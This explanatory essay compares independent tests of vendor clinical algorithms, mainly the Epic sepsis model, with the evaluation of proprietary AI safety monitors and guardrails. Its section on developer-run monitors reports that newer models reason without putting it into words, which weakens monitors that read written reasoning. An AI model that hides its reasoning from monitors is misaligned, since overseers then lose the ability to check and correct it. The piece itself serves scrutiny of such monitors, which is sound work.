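# What independent validation of vendor clinical algorithms predicts for proprietary AI safety monitors

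## Vendor claims, independent validation and AI safety monitors

Hospitals use software that scans patients' records and warns staff when someone looks likely to deteriorate. Companies that run AI models use software that scans conversations and raises a flag, or steps in, when a request or reply looks harmful. In both markets, the buyer often sees an accuracy figure produced by the seller but cannot inspect the product or repeat the test. Health care offers partial evidence of how such products perform on a buyer's own cases, because independent researchers have tested some that hospitals had already bought. One was a sepsis model from the records company Epic, which did much worse in independent testing than Epic's figures suggested. Outsiders have run fewer such tests on AI safety monitors, so the clinical evidence is worth studying, though it is unclear how far it applies to them.

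An AI safety monitor is any software that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity and flags or blocks what looks harmful. A guardrail is a monitor, usually a classifier, that screens single requests or replies. Many monitors are closed products, meaning outsiders cannot inspect their workings, training data or test results.

### From a patient's record to an alert

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital data to calculate a number, usually the chance that the patient has a disease or will develop it within some period. To build one, developers collect the records of past patients and use a rule to label each patient as a case or a non-case. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the rule might use a doctor's diagnosis or a set of laboratory criteria, which do not identify exactly the same patients.

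The developers then fit the model. In logistic regression, one of the simplest and commonest forms, each item in the record (age, heart rate, a blood test) gets a weight. The software adds up the weighted items and squeezes the total into a risk between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

The x's are the patient's values, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Once installed, the software recalculates the risk as new values arrive and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold that the vendor or the hospital has chosen. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also interrupts staff with more false alarms.

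### The developer's test, a test elsewhere and a local test

Developers normally first test a model on patients from the same source as the data used to build it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* defines the standard terms. Internal validation uses the original patient population and mainly checks for overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its own data. External validation uses new patients, either from the same place at another time (temporal validation) or from another place (geographic validation). A systematic review, *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, treats internal validation as the bare minimum and temporal validation as a weak test. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call external validation studies important but often neglected.

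The gap between the two kinds of test is easiest to see when one team reports both. *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival* concerns a slow form of dialysis for very ill patients. The researchers measured their model by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model was trained on patients at UCLA, a Los Angeles hospital, and reached an AUROC of 0.83 on other UCLA patients but 0.66 on 1,790 patients at Cedars-Sinai, across the city. The team had to fill in values missing at the second hospital, which may explain part of the drop.

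A smaller study shows how much a model's performance can depend on where it is tested. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* describes a model built to spot errors in the medication lists of 328 dialysis patients at four centres. The model had an AUROC of 0.72 on the data used to build it. When the researchers rebuilt it on three centres and tested it on the fourth, repeating this for each centre, the pooled AUROC was 0.60. Results for individual centres ranged from 0.46, slightly worse than random guessing, to 0.79. Some of that variation is due to chance, because most centres had fewer than a hundred patients.

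The drop at Cedars-Sinai was probably larger than is typical. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, found that AUROC often declined by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on outside data in the studies that allowed the comparison. Only a third of the studies tested their models on outside data. The likely causes listed in the review are differences in patients, laboratory reference ranges, diagnosis coding and ward routines. Any of these can lower performance even when the developer is honest, and *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, accordingly treats a drop as something to expect and learn from.

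External validation is not always independent. A company can test its own product at a new hospital and still choose the hospital, the label and which results to publish. In independent validation, people with no stake in the finished product test it on data that played no part in building it. Even that does not establish how well the product will work for a particular buyer. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that a good result in one new place never justifies permanently calling a model "externally valid", and that researchers should test it in many places and keep testing over time. The buyer can still do local validation, which means testing the product on the buyer's own cases before relying on it. One method is a silent trial, in which the model runs on live cases and the software records its alerts but shows them to no one who would act on them.

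### What the accuracy figures measure

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Both depend on the threshold, and moving the threshold to raise one lowers the other. The base rate is how common true cases are among everything the model checks. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are true. Staff experience this figure because they see the alerts but not the patients the model didn't flag.

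Suppose that a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have the disease, and that the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 40 of the 50 true cases and misses 10. It also flags a tenth of the 950 patients without the disease, which comes to 95 people. Staff receive 135 alerts, 40 of them true, so the PPV is about 30%. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

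With the numbers above, that is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or 0.296. About seven in ten alerts are wrong, even though both percentages sound high. Staff who learn this may begin to ignore the alerts altogether, which clinicians call alert fatigue.

AUROC cannot warn a buyer about this. It compares one case with one non-case, over and over, so the number of cases in the hospital never enters the calculation, and neither does the threshold. If the scores of cases and of non-cases each follow a bell curve of the same width, the model in the example has an AUROC of about 0.93. That figure would be the same in every row of this table:

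| Setting, per 1,000 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 true cases | 80% | 90% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 true cases | 80% | 90% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 500 true cases | 80% | 90% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 50 true cases, higher threshold | 60% | 97% | 30 | about 29 | 51% |

A buyer who knows only the AUROC cannot tell which of these rows applies. To predict the alert load, the buyer needs the local base rate and the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold that will be used.

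A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to be true cases. A model can rank patients well and still overstate everyone's risk, in which case an alert threshold that worked at one hospital will fire far too often at the next. Researchers often summarise calibration with a slope, which is 1 when predictions spread out as much as they should and falls below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. For the medication model, the slope was 0.87 after the developers corrected statistically for overfitting but 0.36 when they tested it on the centres they had left out, so their own correction gave little indication of how poorly calibrated the model would be elsewhere.

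Sellers of AI monitors more often quote accuracy and F1. Accuracy, in its strict sense, is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The model in the example classifies 895 of 1,000 patients correctly, or 89.5%, while a model that never raises an alert would score 95%. F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, so a low value of either pulls it down. Unlike AUROC, F1 changes with the base rate. The example model has an F1 of 0.43 when 50 patients in 1,000 are true cases and 0.84 when 500 are.

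The make-up of a test set therefore matters as much as the score on it. The monitoring company Fiddler, in its *2025 benchmarks report*, compared its own guardrails with Amazon's and Microsoft's on public data that it had balanced to contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Balanced data can be used to rank products, but it inflates every product's PPV because harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary use. When they are very rare, false alarms can far outnumber true ones. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, in partnership with NVIDIA, which itself makes guard models, compared products by their average F1 across several test sets. Roughly 7% of the prompts are toxic in one of those sets, and 200 of 450 are unsafe in another. A guardrail with the example model's sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of about 38% on the first and 86% on the second, a difference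 that an average hides.

### Guardrails sold to companies that deploy models

AI safety monitors work much like the clinical models. They take in text and produce a score or a category, which a threshold turns into an action. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents one such classifier, lists the usual actions: allow a request, block it, log it, route it elsewhere or escalate it. Blocking has no close parallel in the clinical case, where a nurse or doctor normally reviews an alert before it affects the patient's care.

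Microsoft sells a guardrail called Azure AI Content Safety. It scans text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates the severity of each item as 0, 2, 4 or 6. Customers choose the level at which it blocks content, so a children's game can set a lower threshold than a service for adults. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for the product states that there is "no universally applicable estimate of accuracy", because performance depends on the customer's use and data. The company recommends that people review the system's decisions, and tells customers to evaluate it on real data before deployment and to measure their own false positive and false negative rates.

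This in effect leaves local validation to the buyer. Microsoft suggests starting with 50 rows of text or images per category, which is enough to find only gross failures. If a guardrail catches 40 of 50 harmful items, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. If it flags none of 50 harmless items, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%, which would block many customers on a busy service.

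Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a rival product, Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the product checks users' prompts and models' replies but not the reasoning a model writes before answering. The examples include a bank blocking requests for illegal investment advice and a call centre removing personal details from summaries. Customers adjust the strength of each filter. The filters depend on how confident the product is that text is harmful, which AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* divides into four levels, from none to high, for each category of harm. A different interface, documented in AWS's *GuardrailChecksContentFilterResultEntry*, returns a severity score between 0 and 1, much like the clinical risk score. AWS, too, tells customers to benchmark different settings for their own uses.

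AWS is less cautious in its marketing. When it released a filter for images and text, it advertised detection of harmful content "with up to 88% accuracy". This figure is a maximum, and accuracy alone gives neither sensitivity nor specificity, so a buyer cannot use it to calculate PPV. The software company Mozilla.ai keeps a catalogue of guardrails, in which the entry *Bedrock Guardrails* repeats another AWS figure, up to 99% for a feature that checks replies against formal rules. Under benchmarks, the same entry reads "No benchmark results recorded yet". Someone may still have tested the product, but a buyer who consults the catalogue will find no benchmark result to compare with the vendor's figure.

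Mozilla.ai lists both this product and Microsoft's, under the name *Azure Content Safety*, as proprietary. Outsiders can open an account, send in test cases and count the verdicts, but they cannot examine the model or find out whether their test cases were in its training data. The people whose messages a guardrail screens see even less. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, writes that guardrails get far less scrutiny than the models they govern, and that for a long time they were closed classifiers, visible only when a refusal arrived without an explanation.

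### Open-weight guard models

Some developers, including Meta, Google and Alibaba, publish the weights (trained parameters) of their guard models, so anyone can download and run them. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, covers 18 of them, including Meta's Llama Guard series, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. These models read prompts, replies or both. Companies that use them typically run their own chatbot or agent and want the filter on their own machines.

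OpenAI's version, gpt-oss-safeguard, classifies each piece of text by reasoning from a policy the user writes, rather than from a fixed list of harms. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports mixed results. In an internal test, the larger of the two models matched the correct label under several policies at once for 46.3% of items. On ToxicChat, a public set of user queries to a chatbot, its F1 was 79.3%. The company says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better.

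Outsiders can run gpt-oss-safeguard on ToxicChat, or on any other cases, and publish the results. They cannot reproduce the 46.3%, because the test items and policies are internal. They also cannot test Safety Reasoner, the monitor that OpenAI runs on its own services, which scored 52.2% in the same comparison. Open weights therefore let outsiders produce their own figures, even when they cannot reproduce the vendor's. For example, when an outside leaderboard named GuardBench scored IBM's Granite Guardian models, IBM Research, in *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, called it the models' first public validation, on benchmarks that included some IBM had not tried.

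### Monitors that developers run on their own systems

The largest AI developers also monitor their own models. A company that builds on Claude or ChatGPT gets the developer's monitor with the model rather than buying it separately. So does the general public, which has an interest in whether the monitor stops someone who wants help with a biological weapon.

Anthropic has described its system in some detail in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The system starts with a probe, a small classifier that converts a weighted sum of the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) into a probability of harm. It uses the same logistic formula as clinical models, with activations in place of blood tests. The probe screens all traffic. When it flags an exchange, a second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate language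 model, which reads the reply together with the request that prompted it. The first stage only escalates exchanges and never refuses them, so its threshold can be low. In an earlier version without probes, the first stage escalated about 10% of traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of earlier versions so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chats. They then ran the final system silently on live traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000. A careful hospital would run the same kind of silent trial, and it is better evidence about false alarms than any benchmark, although the vendor ran it and outsiders cannot repeat it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary for a wider audience, presents the 0.05% as the rate of refusals on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues report it as the share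 of all traffic flagged. The flag rate means there was at most one false alarm per 2,000 exchanges, but nobody can calculate the PPV without knowing how many of the flagged exchanges were real attempts to get dangerous help.

Other developers publish less about how their monitors work, or mention it only in passing. OpenAI mentions that smaller, faster classifiers choose which content Safety Reasoner will assess, and that Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background to avoid slowing replies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on safeguards that act while the model is answering, on monitoring after launch and on external safety testing. For all these systems, outsiders see mainly what the developer chooses to publish, plus whatever they can infer from refusals.

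Outside reviewers' access may matter more as monitors change. Many monitors of AI agents read what the model writes, including its written reasoning, and an outside reviewer could in principle read the same text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a growing concern at Anthropic and elsewhere that such monitoring will get worse because more of a model's thinking is not put into words. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that developers need monitors that inspect internal activations directly. To test such a monitor on a closed model, an outsider would need the developer to supply the activations or run the test.

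## Cohort studies of the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, which damages the patient's own organs, affects about 1.7 million adults in the United States each year and kills about 270,000, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Early treatment can save lives, but no single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, and its early signs resemble those of many other illnesses. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the best-known test of Epic's model, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that "when it's unfolding, it's often unclear whether a patient has sepsis or not". Anyone who tests a sepsis model therefore has to choose a definition of sepsis, which also sets when it began, and much of the dispute over Epic's model is about that choice.

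### The first model and Epic's figures

By 2021 more than half of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's record software. Hospitals had been adding Epic's sepsis model since about 2017. The model uses personal details, laboratory results, radiology data and medications, and recalculates a patient's score every 15 minutes.

The first version was a penalised logistic regression. It uses the risk formula given earlier, but the developers choose the weights more cautiously. Ordinary fitting picks the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Penalised fitting also puts a price on large weights, and picks those that minimise

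prediction error + λ × size of the weights

where λ sets the price. An item that improves the predictions only slightly ends up with a weight near zero, so the model is less likely to learn chance patterns. The penalty is no help if patients at the next hospital are different, or if the label was poor to begin with. The weights were also fixed, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so the model did not adapt to the hospital that installed it.

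Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) from three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). Epic told customers that the model's AUROC was 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports this range as a confidence interval from three sites, without a point estimate.

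The model did not need Food and Drug Administration review. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic disputes that the model was secret, and told Fierce Healthcare that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs and that customers could read the accuracy figures on an Epic website. If so, a hospital could inspect far more of this product than a company can inspect of most commercial guardrails. But researchers needed a customer's access to inspect the model, and very few customers had published a test of their own.

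### The Michigan study of 2021

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the Epic sepsis model, which their own hospital, Michigan Medicine, was already using. In their cohort study, they took every eligible patient over a set period and compared the model's scores with what happened to those patients. Such a study can measure how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from those without it, and how many alerts staff would face. It cannot establish whether the alerts made patients better off, because it has no comparison group treated without the model.

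The cohort covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient met federal surveillance criteria, or had a diagnosis code backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure within a few hours of each other. By this definition, 2,552 hospitalisations (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported.

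The researchers counted an alert when the model's score reached 6, a threshold that Michigan Medicine had adopted from within Epic's suggested range. The score reached 6 in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, but not in 1,709 of the hospitalisations with sepsis. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
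| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is 843 / 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is 29,775 / 35,903, or 83%. Positive predictive value is 843 / 6,971, or 12%, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one who had sepsis or would develop it during the stay. Healthcare Innovation reported that staff would need 109 assessments per case if they instead reassessed a patient at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

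An alert is most useful when staff have not already acted, so the researchers checked which patients received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics, leaving 183 whom an alert might have helped.

The 183 patients whom the model flagged and who did not receive timely antibiotics make up 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases. Both Jercich and Pew Charitable Trusts present that 7% as the share the model caught among patients whom clinicians had missed or treated late, which makes the model look worse than it was. Of the 1,709 patients it did not flag, 60% received timely antibiotics anyway, leaving about 680 who had neither an alert nor prompt treatment. Adding the 183 gives roughly 870 late-treated patients, of whom the model flagged about a fifth. Still, only one alert in 38 pointed to such a patient.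 How many of the 183 would have been treated sooner cannot be determined from the study, because that depends on when the alert came and whether anyone acted on it.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected to the threshold of 6, saying in a statement that it suited a rapid response team that wants to screen broadly, and that a higher one would spare ward doctors and nurses many false alarms. This is a fair point about the alert load, but raising the threshold can only add to the 1,709 missed cases and would not change the AUROC.

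Epic also said that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use, and it told Pew Charitable Trusts that they had not calibrated the model for their own patients. If calibrating means rescaling the scores, it keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.63. Only different weights or inputs could have improved the ranking, and the first model's weights were fixed.

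Epic presented the 183 patients as a benefit, saying the model would probably have identified them when they "otherwise might have been missed". It complained that the researchers had overlooked two published studies of the model, and it cited hospitals that had reported fewer sepsis deaths after installing it. Fewer deaths would matter more than any AUROC, but a cohort study of accuracy cannot confirm or refute these reports.

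Epic's strongest objection was that the researchers had defined sepsis differently, and Singh agreed that they had. He explained in the University of Michigan account that Epic had counted patients as cases if hospitals billed them for sepsis, though billing varies between hospitals and departments. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. A model built this way is trained to predict sepsis that clinicians recognise, at about the time they recognise it. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients or health systems.

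Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83 may thus have been accurate measurements of something few hospitals wanted to know. A hospital wants warning before its doctors suspect sepsis. A test that dates sepsis to the doctor's own action can give a model credit for detecting that action. This is a form of label leakage, and the first model did use antibiotic orders among its inputs. The drop to 0.63 can't be attributed to the label alone, however, because the hospital and the years also differed, and either could have lowered the score.

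### Nine more hospitals

A result from one hospital may not be typical. In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues reported on the same model at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, which included much of the COVID-19 pandemic. Patel and colleagues later obtained each hospital's figures from Lyons's team.

| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
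|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The model performed below Epic's range at all nine hospitals. At hospital A, the largest, it did little better than guessing. Every hospital had tens of thousands of encounters, so chance cannot explain differences this large.

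The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A high base rate does not by itself lower an AUROC, so the difference must come from the patients. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is hard to distinguish from other illnesses in very sick people. A chemotherapy patient, for example, may have abnormal blood counts and a fast pulse without an infection. The researchers concluded that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients.

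The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC depends largely on hospitals A and B. It is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals but about −0.2 without those two. Hospital H had a middling sepsis rate and an AUROC of 0.60, while E had a higher rate and an AUROC of 0.70. A buyer who knew only each hospital's sepsis rate could have guessed that the model would perform poorly at A and B but could not have ranked the other seven.

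Not every outside test of the first model went badly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of the range Epic had stated. Epic's figure was attainable, but it was a poor predictor of how the model would perform at a hospital picked at random.

### Two county emergency departments

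The data from the hospitals above mostly covered admitted patients. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the first model on people arriving at two public emergency departments in Houston, Texas, most of them Hispanic or Black. Patients had sepsis during 5,433 (3.7%) of the 145,885 encounters studied in 2023.

The threshold was again 6, but alerts appeared in 4.9% of encounters, compared with 18% of hospitalisations at Michigan, so the same setting can produce very different workloads. Emergency departments see many people with minor complaints, and in Houston the alert appeared only when staff opened the patient's chart.

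Over the whole stay, the model flagged 2,253 of the 5,433 sepsis patients, a sensitivity of 41%, and its positive predictive value (PPV) was 31%. Both figures are better than Michigan's, but half of the 2,253 patients were flagged after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was 0 minutes. When Ostermayer and colleagues counted only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert, sensitivity fell to 14.7% and PPV to 7.6%.

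The six-hour figures are less reliable than they look. The researchers calculated the 14.7% sensitivity by dividing 550 timely alerts by 3,730 cases, which left out 1,703 sepsis patients whose alerts fell outside the window. Dividing by all 5,433 cases gives 10%. In their timing analysis, however, they counted 1,126 alerts in the six hours before sepsis, about twice as many, which would give 21%. All three sensitivities are low, and the discrepancy does not affect the finding that half the alerts came too late.

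Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alert that fired at random. Its specificity was 95.5%, compared with 95.3% for Epic's model in the six-hour test. About 98% of the patients it left unflagged were free of sepsis, the same as for Epic's model. Any alert that rarely fires will score well on these measures when few patients have the disease, so a vendor that quotes only specificity hasn't shown that its model is better than a random alert. Epic's model was clearly better than chance at detecting sepsis, because the random alert's sensitivity was only 1.3%.

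The alert was live throughout the study. Doctors who saw it may have ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis required both. Some patients may therefore have counted as sepsis cases partly because the model flagged them, which would make the model look more accurate than it was.

### Payments to hospitals that adopted the model

Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before anyone independent published a test of it. Convenience was probably one reason, because the model came with record software they already used, and money may have been another. In July 2021 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms (summarised in Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*). The payments came through the Honor Roll, a programme Epic launched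 in 2017 that rewards customers for installing its newer features.

Epic answered that it does not charge for the sepsis model and that the programme is voluntary. Hospitals that joined had to use a model for early prediction of sepsis, but it could be another vendor's or their own. The programme continues, and Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic’s 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* mentions a grant of $755,000 to one Louisiana health system.

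None of this shows whether the model works, but it makes the model's use in hundreds of hospitals weaker evidence that it does. Glenn Cohen, a health law specialist at Harvard, told STAT that if Epic was in effect paying for adoption, its adoption rates meant something different. Staff at several large health systems also told STAT that the model often missed sepsis and raised false alarms. Some hospitals saw benefits after spending at least a year refining it.

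### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, which drew on company documents, reported that Epic now recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it, and was moving to a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. These changes closely match the main criticisms, but the documents as reported do not show that the independent studies prompted them.

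The new label is Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on the SOFA score, a standard scale of organ failure. This ties sepsis to the patient's condition rather than to billing. The label still depends on clinicians, because researchers usually infer a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody suspected of infection or treated for it does not count as a case.

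Epic also replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pulse is above 110 and then whether the patient is over 70, and attaches a number to each final group. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each one fitted to the errors that remain:

new score = old score + η × next tree

Here η is a small number that keeps any one tree from dominating. Unlike a plain weighted sum, the trees can learn to treat a fast pulse differently in young and old patients, but they are harder for a hospital to check by reading the formula.

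### The four-system test of 2026

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Wong and a coauthor, Singh, had both worked on the critical 2021 study, which made the team less likely to favor the product. Each health system had trained the model on its own past patients, and the researchers then collected data from the day it went into use. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version at three sites, a figure the researchers source to an online meeting with two Epic employees.

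This time the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, consistent with the vendor's figure. To compare alert loads, the researchers found the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each health system.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
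| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. Even at Oregon, about three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis. Judging each 15-minute score instead of each patient, by whether sepsis followed within four hours, gives a PPV of 2% to 4% at every site.

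The thresholds differ just as much. A score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory, in Georgia, even though both had trained the model on their own records. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, possibly far fewer, while Emory's staff would have faced many more false alarms with Michigan's. A single recommended threshold, like the one that came with the first model, cannot suit both.

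As in the nine-hospital study, the model performed worse where patients were sicker. Michigan and Oregon supplied data only from large referral centres, where most sepsis began after patients left the emergency department. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis began in the emergency department. Sepsis already present when patients arrive is generally easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long and complicated stay.

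The last row of the table concerns patients excluded from the test. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, because early scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and so excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of all sepsis cases. The rule is defensible, since a model can hardly give early warning of sepsis that is already present on arrival, but the product had no usable score for these patients. Because the study reports the exclusions, they can be counted as missed cases, which lowers a sensitivity of 60% to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

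Part of the apparent improvement from 0.63 in 2021 to the new range comes from the choice of patients and label rather than the new software. The four health systems also ran the old model in the background on the same patients, and it scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The top of that range is far above the 0.63 that the same model scored at Michigan, and above its scores at all nine hospitals in the 2023 study.

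Comparing the two versions of the Epic sepsis model in the same cohorts is fairer. The new version did better at all four health systems and at every threshold. At 60% sensitivity, the old version's positive predictive value was only 7% to 14%. The new version also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

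Two features of the design still favoured the new version. The test used Sepsis-3, the definition on which Epic had built the new version, whereas the old one was trained on a different definition. Also, only the new version's alerts reached staff. If an alert led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient with failing organs, that patient met the definition of sepsis and the alert counted as correct. The old model ran silently, so its alerts could not influence diagnoses in this way. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have inflated the new model's accuracy, but they found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. A silent trial of both versions would have avoided this bias, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care and could not turn them off.

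The researchers did not measure whether the new version reduced deaths. They also could not determine how it performs without local training, because every site had trained it locally. Hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations were still running the original.

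## Re-analyses of sepsis alerts under different ways of counting

Epic's sepsis models update each patient's score every 15 to 20 minutes, so a four-day stay produces about 300 to 400 scores. To calculate an AUROC, researchers have to decide which of these scores to use, whether a "case" is a patient or a single prediction, what counts as sepsis and which patients to include. Some of these decisions can change the same model's AUROC by more than 0.2, which is larger than the gap between Epic's figures for its original model and Michigan's figure.

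### Scores from before and after doctors act

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, re-evaluated the original model at Michigan Medicine, using 77,582 hospitalisations from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They gave each hospitalisation the highest score the model had produced before a cut-off. They then moved the cut-off from discharge to the moment when the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and then to the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, if that came sooner. They took any such order as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

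| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 includes scores from after sepsis had begun, so it does not measure prediction. The 0.62 is close to the 0.63 from the 2021 study at the same hospital. Before any sign of treatment, the PPV was about the same as the sepsis rate among all patients, so staff would have done as well by checking patients at random.

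At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 79% of sepsis patients, and five in six flagged patients did not have sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* wrongly describes the 0.87 as the model correctly identifying a high-risk patient 87% of the time.

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is possible because clinicians usually act before a patient meets the criteria for sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of the orders came before that point. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so it raises its score at the next update. Forty-five minutes later, a laboratory result completes the criteria. A researcher who counts every score up to that moment will credit the model with an early warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis first.

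The model scores well because its inputs already reflect someone's knowledge of the answer, a problem called label leakage. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

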